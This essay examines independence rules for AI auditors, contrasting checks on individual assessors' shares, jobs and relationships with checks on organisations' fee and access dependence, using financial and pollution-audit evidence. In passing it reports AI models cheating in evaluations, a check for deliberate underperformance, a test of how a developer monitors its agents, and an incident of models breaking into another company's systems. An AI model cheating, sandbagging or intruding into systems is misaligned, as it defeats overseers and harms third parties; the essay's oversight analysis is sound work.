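# Independence Requirements for AI Auditors: Testing the Individual or the Organisation

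## AI auditors and the meaning of independence

Independence requirements for AI auditors limit the ties that a person or organisation may have to an AI company whose systems they assess. Like the similar rules for financial auditors and judges, they exist because people who rely on an assessment can seldom repeat the work and have to trust whoever did it. Governments increasingly ask people to trust AI assessments. In September 2026 California adopted what its governor's office describes as the first US standards for independent third-party AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

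Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, observed that people often use auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give clearer definitions. Evaluation measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and assessment covers either activity or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment of whether a company's information is accurate or its conduct meets the applicable standards. An assessor, then, is anyone who does any of this work, and an auditor is an assessor who checks against set criteria. The developer is the company under assessment, and the assessing organisation is the firm, non-profit or public body that employs the assessor and issues the report.

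### Who assesses AI systems

The first assessment of a new AI model usually comes from the developer's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a typical two-stage process in which internal teams examine what a model can do and then whether its safeguards work. Outsiders may confirm or supplement either stage. Insiders have the advantage of knowing how the system was developed and where its weaknesses might lie. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, treats self-assessment as valuable in its own right and as a frequent starting point for independent work. But a developer that wants to release a product quickly also decides whether it is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign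 off early.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, call a company's assessment of its own products "first-party" and an assessment by a provider under contract to that company "second-party". They reserve "third-party" for reviewers with no contract with the company, such as those a government appoints. They add that the line between contractor and third party is unclear in practice, and that people describe the work of both as an "independent audit". A reader therefore cannot tell from that phrase alone who paid. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Few people would understand "third party" to mean this.

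Non-profit evaluators do much of the outside evaluation of the most capable models. METR, Transluce and SecureBio are among the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations in December 2025, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR assessed whether that model, or models soon to follow, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI-assisted review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of cheating, but also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's conclusion also rested partly on what OpenAI chose to tell it, since OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions raised METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

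Government assessors such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers have fixed safety problems these tests found. The newest type of assessor is the independent verification organisation, or IVO, a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an IVO's findings apply only to a defined version and use of a system, so that a favourable result for one product does not become a general endorsement of its maker. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, 2026) surveys other proposals, including a single testing body, a government office that approves systems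 before release, and assessors embedded in AI companies.

Despite this variety, developers still have most of the power over evaluation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that safety claims rest "entirely" on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. This is an overstatement, since the public institutes also run tests. But Kalkar and colleagues also find that outside evaluation typically happens when a developer opts in or commissions it, and that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

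### Conflict of interest, independence and objectivity

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. An assessor who owns shares in a developer has a conflict from the first day of the job, even if she goes on to write a harsh report on the developer, so saying that she has a conflict does not accuse her of wrongdoing.

Independence describes an assessor's position, which must be free from ties and controls that could influence the assessment. Objectivity is an unbiased state of mind. A person can have either without the other. The shareholder above may be objective, and someone with no ties to the company may be biased against it.

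Rules mostly deal with position because outsiders can check it. They can look up a shareholding, a past job or a contract, but they cannot inspect a state of mind, and even the person concerned may misjudge it. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on research into expert judgement, point out that bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present their results, without any conscious intent. A sincere declaration of impartiality is therefore weak evidence of it. Because ties are only a proxy for bias, rules based on them exclude some former employees who would have been fair and who knew exactly where to look, and admit people whose bias comes from friendship, rivalry or conviction.

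Financial auditors draw a related distinction between independence in fact and independence in appearance. An assessor is independent in fact when nothing compromises her judgement, and independent in appearance when a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would see no good cause to doubt it. Appearance matters because an assessment is useful only if people who did not take part in it can rely on it. If an assessor's husband works for the developer, her report may fail to persuade those people even if it is flawless.

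An AI auditor can have no financial stake in a developer and still be unable to carry out an assessment on their own terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, data and model access. The study relied on documents and covered a small sample of twelve African evaluation projects. Where evaluators designed the tests but did not control the resources needed to run them, they never achieved more than partial independence. The same problem can arise among public bodies. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute created new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data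 into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum standard under which evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. Kalkar and colleagues say explicitly that an evaluator may still hold values and views about AI, so long as they do not decide the findings in advance.

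### Three questions behind every independence test

Anyone who writes an independence test has to settle three things:

1. Whose ties count?
2. Which ties count?
3. What follows when someone has one?

An independence test for AI auditors can be narrow or wide. The narrowest covers only the person who does the work. Wider tests add that person's spouse and close family, then colleagues on the same project, then managers who can change the report. The widest covers the assessing organisation, along with its owners, funders and other business.

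Financial ties, such as shares and fees, are the easiest to write into a rule. Employment is nearly as easy, and a rule can require a cooling-off period, which is a fixed interval between working for a company and assessing it, or the reverse. Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods in both directions, since the hope of a future job can influence an assessor as much as a past job can. Political and ideological commitments are much harder to handle. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but they leave political and ideological ones to further research.

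The answers to the third question range from mild to severe. Under disclosure, the assessor reports the tie, the work goes ahead and readers judge the tie for themselves. Under recusal, the conflicted person steps aside from one matter while the organisation continues with it. A screen supports recusal with practical measures that keep the person away from the matter, its files and its fees. The most severe response is to exclude the whole organisation, either because the organisation itself has a tie or because of imputation, a rule that treats one person's conflict as the conflict of everyone who works there.

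Real rules combine these answers in different ways. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that would recuse an individual who holds direct equity in the developer (shares or options in the company itself), or whose immediate family member does. They also propose that IVOs should not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. This rule applies to the organisation, so replacing the individual assessor would not satisfy it.

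Two hypothetical assessors of the same AI developer show why it matters whether independence is tested for the individual or the organisation. Priya works for a testing firm. She owns no shares in the developer, has never worked there and has no friends or relatives on its staff. But her firm earns 70 per cent of its income from the developer's fees, and the contract is up for renewal in the spring. Tomás works for a non-profit that takes no money from any AI company, but he owns shares in the developer worth twice his annual salary.

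Priya passes a test of the individual and Tomás fails it, while a test of the organisation reverses those results. Either test, used alone, would approve an assessor whom a sensible reader would want to know more about. Priya's case is plausible. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessor organisations as relatively small and therefore vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate.

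The two cases also need different remedies. Tomás can step aside for a colleague without shares, which removes the problem unless he runs the non-profit or contributes to the final report. Recusing Priya would not help, because her replacement would work for the same firm, under the same managers, with the same renewal approaching. Someone would have to change who pays the firm or choose another firm. This is a reason to be wary of any policy that treats an assessment as independent because the individual auditors meet strict personal rules.

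AI auditing has no assessors to spare, and applying both tests would exclude Priya's firm as well as Tomás. Using both would be good advice if there were more assessors.

### A small pool of experts

At least for the most capable AI models, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of leading developers and the evaluators those developers hire, according to Kalkar and colleagues, who cite Groves, Winecoff and Bogen. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, so their research is better evidence of how the field looks from inside than of its exact size.

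Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the United Kingdom offer AI assurance goods or services, about 80 of them specialists. Most of these companies probably don't assess the newest systems. Checking a hiring tool for bias, for instance, requires different skills from testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating increasingly autonomous AI systems were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is even roughly right, a large assurance industry can coexist with a severe shortage of people able to assess the newest systems.

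The shortage and the conflicts both arise because many people learn how frontier models work at the leading developers, which have the models, the computing power and the unpublished methods. Those companies commonly pay staff partly in shares or options, so someone who leaves to become an assessor may have both useful expertise and a financial stake in her former employer. Even the literature on independence reflects this overlap. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI until 2024, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI models. They are proposing rules for their own line of work, though that is no reason to dismiss their proposals.

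No rule about money would remove all the overlap between AI evaluators and developers. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, whom Kalkar and colleagues quote, see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often share professional networks, friends and "similar schools of thought" about which AI risks matter. The fear is a monoculture in which assessors overlook the same things as the people they assess. An assessor who owns shares in a developer can sell them, but it is less clear what she should do if she learned the subject from the people she now assesses.

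Charnock and colleagues conclude that barring everyone with past connections to a frontier developer would probably be "both impractical and undesirable", and they put more weight on disclosure and on managing conflicts in proportion to their seriousness. The argument is persuasive for individuals, since a former employee may be the only available expert on a particular kind of safeguard. It is weaker for organisations that depend on a developer's fees, because new funding can be found much sooner than new experts can be trained. Kalkar and colleagues want policymakers to pay for training and certification to enlarge the pool of experts. Until it grows, it matters a great deal whether a rule applies to the individual or the organisation. Recusing one shareholder removes one member of an assessing organisation's team, whereas treating all her colleagues as if they held her shares could rule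 out the entire organisation.

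## Testing the individual assessor's ties

A test of the individual covers one named person's connections to the developer: what she owns, where she has worked or hopes to work, whom she lives with, who her friends are and what she believes about AI. These ties need different remedies. An assessor can sell listed shares in a few minutes, but selling assets does not remove a friendship, and a cooling-off period will not change her view of whether AI is dangerous.

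In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested whether a conflict of interest changes what assessors believe as well as what they report. They gave participants information about a company that was up for sale and assigned them roles, including auditor for the buyer and auditor for the seller. The auditors' public valuations favoured their own side. So did their private judgements, even though the researchers rewarded accuracy, which suggests that the participants believed their biased figures. The participants had no professional reputation or legal duties at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the bias would be among working auditors. But if the researchers are right about the mechanism, telling assessors to be honest will achieve little, because biased assessors already believe they are being honest.

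### Shares and options

Tomás, the hypothetical non-profit assessor, owns shares worth twice his annual salary in a developer. If his critical report lowered the share price by 5 per cent, he would lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year's pay. His shares have the same effect as an employment contract that docked his wages for finding a dangerous flaw, which nobody would write. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor's payment should never depend on the results of the audit, but part of an auditor's wealth does depend on them if she owns equity in the developer.

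Two sets of proposed rules for AI deal with equity directly. One is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of December 2025, by Conrad Stosz and colleagues. Most of AEF-1 concerns the conditions of the work, which Adan and colleagues summarise as access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Kalkar and colleagues endorse its recusal rule for direct equity, which extends to immediate family. They mention no minimum holding and no exception for junior staff.

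Brundage and colleagues start with an equally strict rule that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but a footnote relaxes it. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company and should disclose any indirect conflicts, while everyone else on the audit need only disclose the equity they hold. They relax the rule because experts are scarce and many of them own such equity.

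| Situation | AEF-1, as Kalkar and colleagues report it | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The lead assessor holds direct equity | Recusal | Not allowed |
| Another team member holds direct equity | Recusal | Allowed, with disclosure |
| An immediate family member holds direct equity | Recusal | The footnote on equity does not mention family |
| The assessor holds the shares through a fund | Outside the recusal rule | Disclosure, with detailed standards still to come |

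The relaxed version makes sense if the lead auditor decides what the audit concludes. Brundage and colleagues give the lead responsibility for the scope, conclusions and reporting of the whole audit, but they also expect audits to rely heavily on specialists. If only one member of the team understands how a model might help someone make a pathogen, the lead can hardly overrule her on it, and her shares matter as much as the lead's would. Brundage and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which the lead is a "front" for a subcontractor who does the real work. It would be better to base the restriction on influence than on job title, and to keep shareholders from working on any finding that nobody else on the team can check.

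In a very small team the two rules hardly differ, and an assessor working alone is the lead by default. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one such case, a 2026 pilot in which a single METR employee spent three weeks testing how the developer Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents.

Tomás may not be able to sell his shares, which would be the obvious remedy. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that many frontier AI companies were still private, which makes it difficult for former employees to sell at short notice. Because private shares have no public market, the holder generally has to find a buyer, often with the company's consent, or wait for the company to arrange a sale. Even after the company lists on a stock market, employees commonly have to wait some months before they can sell. A developer that decides which former employees may sell, and when, can make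 an assessor rich or keep him waiting, a power it would not have over someone with ordinary listed shares.

She could give the shares up instead, but if she joined a successful developer early, they might be most of what she owns, and few people would give that up for an assessor's salary. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rule for financial auditors offers a useful model. An auditor who acquires an interest without seeking it, such as through an inheritance, must dispose of it as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 days after she knows about it and has the right to dispose of it. A similar rule for AI assessors could require former employees to sell within 30 days of their first real opportunity and to stay away from the developer's systems until then.

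A recused shareholder could still assess other developers, because both equity rules cover only shares in the company under assessment. But her shares could then bias her against the company she assesses. If she owns shares in one developer and assesses its closest rival, she stands to gain from a harsh report that delays the rival's next model. She should at least have to disclose her shares in the competitor, and a large holding should disqualify her.

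Holdings through funds are usually much less worrying. Suppose an assessor has $100,000 in an index fund that has 2 per cent of its assets in the developer. A 5 per cent fall in the developer's shares would cost her $100. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting existing rules on auditors' investments for such cases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule already exempts small stakes in diversified funds that invest in an audit client. But the amount at risk matters more than whether the holding is direct or indirect. An assessor with most of her savings in one technology company that owns a large part of the developer holds only indirect equity in the developer, yet she could lose a great deal from an unfavourable report.

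### Past and future employers

A former employee may feel loyal to her old colleagues, or she may have left in anger and want to prove the developer wrong. She may also end up assessing her own work. An engineer who designed a developer's monitoring system is a poor choice to judge whether it is sound, even if she sold her shares long ago, because she will tend to look for the weaknesses she already considered when designing it.

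The assessor's knowledge of the company is also the best reason to employ her. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR reported after the pilot at Anthropic that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

A cooling-off period is a compromise between these concerns. While the former employee waits, her loyalties may weaken, her old colleagues may move on and the systems she built may go out of use. AI systems are replaced unusually fast. Kalkar and colleagues cite a gap of about two months between model releases at leading laboratories, so a one-year period would cover roughly six releases. By then the engineer might find little of her work left to assess, although her expertise would also have become dated.

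A shareholding does not shrink with time, and may gain value over the year. A developer's former employee who still holds shares in it therefore needs to satisfy separate rules on past employment and equity. If she designed something that is still in use, she should be recused from assessing it, however long ago she left. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would allow recent employees a narrow technical role instead.

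The hope of a future job is harder to detect, since it may exist only in the assessor's mind. An assessor who expects to apply to a developer next year has a reason to avoid annoying it now. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, offer some evidence on how much this matters, because their analysts often go on to work for companies whose debt they have rated.

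In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who made this move. They measured how the gap between these analysts' ratings and other agencies' ratings changed over time. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. The researchers found no evidence that they also inflated the ratings of other companies they covered, so a general tendency to rate generously is unlikely to explain the result.

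By contrast, Elisabeth Kempf concluded in *The Job Rating Game* (2020) that the prospect of a job at an investment bank can encourage analysts to rate accurately, because accuracy shows that they are worth hiring. Kempf linked analysts at Moody's to their later careers and to the securitised debt they had rated, and found that the more accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at investment banks.

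These findings can be reconciled. Cornaggia and colleagues examined how analysts treated the company that went on to hire them, whereas Kempf examined how good analysts were in general and who was hired as a result. An ambitious analyst could be careful with nearly every company but lenient with the one that might hire her. If so, a sensible rule would focus less on assessors who might some day work in industry and more on an assessor who is discussing a job with a particular developer now. It would require her to report the first serious conversation about a job and to step aside from that developer's assessment at once. US law requires rating agencies to review an analyst's recent ratings when she leaves for a company she helped to rate. Assessing organisations could do the same without slowing anyone's career.

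AI assessors are in a somewhat different position from credit analysts. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments, which supports Kempf's more optimistic account. A developer that wants its products tested properly might well hire the assessor who gave it the most trouble. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an assessor who wants to work for one can guess fairly accurately which one might hire her.

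*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators could have to wait before joining a developer they assessed or one of its competitors, and points to similar rules in nuclear power, banking supervision and financial auditing. In US banking, for example, senior examiners of a bank may not take a job there for a year after leaving the regulator. The paper acknowledges that waiting periods restrict careers and make recruitment harder. Including competitors makes both problems much worse in AI, where a person who assessed one frontier developer could be shut out of all the others. Assessing organisations might have to pay people during the wait, or accept that some good candidates will not apply.

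### Family, friends and shared beliefs

A couple usually shares the gains and losses from either partner's investments, so it makes sense that AEF-1 treats an immediate family member's equity like the assessor's own. A salary can matter just as much. If an assessor's husband works for the developer but owns no shares, the equity rule as Kalkar and colleagues report it would not require her to step aside, yet he could lose his job if her report halts a product. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires assessors to disclose potential conflicts, which should include his job.

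Divestment cannot resolve a conflict that arises from the job an assessor's husband holds at the developer. Whether she should be recused depends on what he does there. If he runs the safety team whose work she would assess, she should have no part in the assessment. If he manages the developer's offices in another country, disclosure to her employer may be enough. A fixed rule about relatives' jobs would be simpler to enforce, but it would treat both cases the same.

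Friendship can make an assessor accept a spoken assurance she would otherwise have checked, or soften a sentence because she knows who will have to answer for it. No public record lists people's friends, and "friend" can mean anyone from a former flatmate to someone she met twice at conferences. A workable rule would require assessors to disclose only close friendships with people responsible for the systems under assessment, and would recuse them from assessing those friends' work.

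Even a perfect declaration at the start of an assessment would miss friendships that begin later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that long-term proximity to a developer's staff could threaten an evaluator's independence. It suggests rotating evaluators between reviews or having colleagues who do not work at the developer's offices check the findings. Rotation requires each new evaluator to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Review by colleagues seems to take less effort, and it is the only one of the two safeguards available to an organisation with no spare evaluators. In financial auditing, registered US audit firms must describe in writing any relationships that might reasonably bear on their independence before they accept an engagement, and again every year. AI assessors should also have to renew their personal declarations periodically.

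Individual rules handle shared beliefs worse than any other tie. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a self-described member of the AI safety community, calls that community a "social cluster" of people who care about extinction risks from superintelligence, and names Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute as its most notable evaluation organisations. Such beliefs could bias an assessor in either direction. An assessor who fears that AI will kill everyone may see an ambiguous result as a warning, but the same assessor may also think one developer is the most responsible competitor in a dangerous race and give it the benefit of the doubt.

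Recusal makes little sense as a remedy for opinions about AI, because anyone who has studied AI long enough to assess it will have some. Better remedies govern how the assessment is done. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors preregister their evaluations, which means writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. This prevents an assessor from quietly moving the threshold for failure when a developer they favour crosses it. Kalkar and colleagues add that reports should separate planned tests from later exploration and let readers trace each finding to its evidence and to the decisions behind the analysis.

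These methods do little about beliefs that affect which questions assessors ask. A team that cares only about catastrophes may test for them flawlessly and never check whether a system discriminates against job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have lawmakers decide which risks call for independent verification, and leave the assessors to apply those criteria. That would at least open the choice of risks to public argument.

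### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for most of these ties, and Brundage and colleagues rely on it for every shareholder except the lead auditor. It works only if people who learn of a conflict adjust for it correctly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether they do, using jars of coins.

Some participants had to estimate how much money each jar contained after a brief look from a distance. Others examined the jars more closely and advised the first group. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones. Only some of the participants whose advisers were paid for high estimates learned about this arrangement.

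Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. Disclosure made the advice worse, perhaps because the advisers expected their partners to discount it or felt that the warning gave them permission to exaggerate. The partners discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their own estimates averaged about $14 with unconflicted advice, $17 with a hidden conflict and $18 with a disclosed one.

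Advising on a coin jar is very different from writing a safety report. The advisers had no professional reputation to protect, and nobody was going to check their work, whereas an AI assessor who exaggerates in public may have to defend her evidence to other experts. But readers of her report, like the participants with the jars, don't know how far to discount what they are told. If she has $50,000 in shares, they can't tell whether to trust her conclusion a little less or ignore it.

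Disclosure can also deter people from acquiring conflicts. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict tended to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. The public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes that Brundage and colleagues propose could have this effect, at least on people who are able to sell their stakes. For people who can't sell, disclosure will do more good if it goes first to somebody who can act on it, rather than to the public. A lead auditor who knows about a specialist's shares, for example, can give the sensitive test to a colleague.

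### The argument for testing individuals

The case for concentrating on individuals has three premises:

1. People make the judgements that go into an assessment.
2. Ties differ from one person to another within the same organisation.
3. Excluding whole organisations wastes scarce experts.

If these are true, it seems sensible to examine each assessor's ties and remove only the people who have them.

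Individual assessors make the important judgements. An assessor has to decide whether a model's strange behaviour is a harmless quirk or a sign of something worse, and she cannot look the answer up. There is also some evidence that personal responsibility improves the work, since Brundage and colleagues cite research in financial auditing that found better results when lead auditors had to sign their findings. But an assessor can judge only what her organisation gives her. If her managers negotiated three days of access and agreed not to examine the training data, she cannot assess what those terms kept from her, however impartial she is.

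AI agents also do some of the work in an assessment. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes as often unreliable. Rules about an assessor's shares or spouse do not cover the agents' work. As assessors automate more of their work, they will need another way to establish that it is sound.

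The claim that ties differ within an organisation is clearly correct for shares, marriages and past jobs, but much less convincing for beliefs and friendships. If an organisation recruits from a small community whose members read the same essays and attend the same parties, replacing one assessor with another will change very little. If the organisation has a contract with the developer, all its assessors share that tie.

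The premise about waste is the strongest of the three. Suppose, for illustration, that each assessor has a 15 per cent chance of a disqualifying tie to a particular developer, independently of her colleagues. An organisation with 20 assessors would lose three to recusal on average. The chance that none of the 20 has such a tie is 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 4 per cent, so a rule that excluded an organisation because of any one person's tie would rule out about 96 per cent of organisations of this size. Ties probably cluster, because former colleagues tend to recruit one another, so the rule would exclude fewer organisations than this suggests, but the loss would still be severe.

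Recusal can, however, remove expertise that the audit needs. If one of the three recused people is the organisation's only expert on biological weapons, the remaining 17 may produce an independent report that misses the main danger. The organisation would then have to borrow an expert or let the conflicted expert answer questions without writing conclusions. It would also have to keep her away from the rest of the audit, and the benefit of recusal depends on whether it can do that in a small office.

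An assessor with no personal ties still has a manager, who may set her deadlines, edit her draft and decide whether to renew her contract. Widening the test to include everyone who can alter the report would catch a manager who owns shares in the developer. Requiring the lead assessor to sign the report would give her a reason to resist changes she disagrees with. Secure employment would also help. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, offers one model. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a trust rather than Meta holds the members' contracts, and a separate set of trustees must consent before anyone can end one early.

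Checks on an assessor's personal ties help little when the pressure comes from her organisation's position. Her managers may have no shares in the developer and no relatives there, and still worry about losing its fees or its cooperation. Adan and colleagues draw on work by Meredith Whittaker, who argues that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure come under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their future access, even when no one censors them. An assessor can pick up that pressure from her colleagues without receiving any improper instruction.

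Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found in an experiment that assigning auditors a client was enough to bias their valuation of a fictional company. These auditors would have passed any test of personal ties, because they could not have owned shares in the company, worked for it or been married to an employee.

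## Testing the assessor's organisation

A test of the organisation covers an assessing organisation's ties to a developer, regardless of who does the assessment. Fees are the most obvious tie, and Priya's firm, which gets 70 per cent of its income from one developer, is an extreme case. But a non-profit that charges nothing may still depend on a developer for computing power or early access to models, and its staff may be just as aware of that dependence as Priya is of her firm's contract.

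### How an organisation comes to depend on a developer

A developer that chooses its own assessor can replace it without asking anyone to change a report. If it hires a more lenient firm next year, other assessors learn which kind of report keeps a client. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another that offered it, and investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

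Selling advice to the same client makes the dependence worse. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other services. Tech Policy Press argues that the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Selling advice can also mean that an assessor has to check her own colleagues' work.

A consulting ban prevents both problems by forbidding an assessing organisation to sell advice to the companies it assesses. The drawback is that whoever finds a flaw in a safeguard often knows best how to repair it. A sensible ban would let assessors recommend repairs in their reports but not sell a separate contract to carry them out.

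An assessing organisation and a developer may also share a backer. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, reports in *Funders* that Tallinn gave it $600,000 in January 2025. The gift is not evidence of bias, but testing the independence of Epoch's individual employees would not reveal it.

Developers can also support an assessor without giving it money. They usually charge for their models by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, and long tests of AI agents use many tokens. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer stopped providing them, METR would have to find the money to buy tokens or run fewer tests.

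Access is even harder to replace, because only the developer can grant it. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that part of METR's job is to assess developers' arguments that their models are safe, and that these arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained the models.

### Fee dependence in numbers

Fee dependence is easy to calculate by dividing one developer's fees by the assessing organisation's total income. Financial auditing offers two benchmarks. Under the United Kingdom's ethical standard for auditors, a firm may not audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10 per cent of the firm's fee income, and the limit for most unlisted companies is 15 per cent. The international code of ethics for accountants sets a 15 per cent threshold for listed companies and other public interest clients. If a client's fees exceed that threshold for two consecutive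 years, the firm must consider an outside review of its audit, and after five years it must normally resign.

An evaluator that earns all its income from frontier developers would receive 25 per cent from each of four clients paying equal fees, or 20 per cent from each of five. If the fees were unequal, the largest client's share would be higher. The evaluator would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 per cent and ten to meet the 10 per cent limit, and there are not that many developers at the frontier.

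Income from other sources can lower the shares. In the invented example below, five developers pay an evaluator a combined $10 million a year.

| Developer | Fees | Share with no other income | Share with $15 million of other income | Share with $25 million of other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.5 million | 35% | 14% | 10% |
| B | $2.5 million | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| C | $2.0 million | 20% | 8% | 6% |
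| D | $1.2 million | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| E | $0.8 million | 8% | 3% | 2% |

If its five clients are its only source of income, the evaluator breaches the 15 per cent limit for three of them and the 10 per cent limit for four. It needs about $13 million from other sources to meet the 15 per cent limit and $25 million to meet the 10 per cent limit. In general, if a share *s* of an organisation's income comes from *n* developers, the largest of them must provide at least *s/n*. An evaluator with five developer clients can therefore meet the 10 per cent limit only if they provide no more than half its income. An evaluator that serves four or five frontier developers and does little else will almost certainly exceed both limits.

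FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, has set itself a stricter limit. Its *We are committed to transparency* caps revenue from all for-profit AI developers combined at 10 per cent of the group's total, and counts money from charities acting on a developer's behalf towards that cap. This may suit a charity with generous donors, but a whole industry of assessors cannot adopt it unless someone else provides at least 90 per cent of their revenue.

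A firm can also pass the test and still depend on a client. Enron's fees came to less than 1 per cent of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have met either benchmark easily. Its Houston office, which handled the Enron account, had much more to lose. The international code treats one office's or one partner's reliance on a client as a threat in its own right. AI rules should do the same, because a consultancy with billions of dollars in revenue will look independent of any developer, even if its AI safety team has only one client.

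A new assessor's first client provides all its fee income, so applying a limit on the share of fees from any one client from the first day would keep new firms out of a field that badly needs them. A grace period of two or three years, during which firms publicly disclose that share, seems a fair compromise.

### Evidence from factory audits

The best evidence that an organisation's position affects its findings comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private firm to audit them every year. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for false reports.

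These safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was often higher. Many audits were priced below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half the plants under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

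- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
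- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to these repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the standard. The changes cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. The plants also polluted less, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to learn the truth. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

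Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Within the same firm, reports were more truthful when the plant did not choose and pay the firm, so the new system did not succeed by replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The difference is hard to explain if bias comes only from individual auditors' personal ties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as one package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if a plant could still choose its auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat visits.

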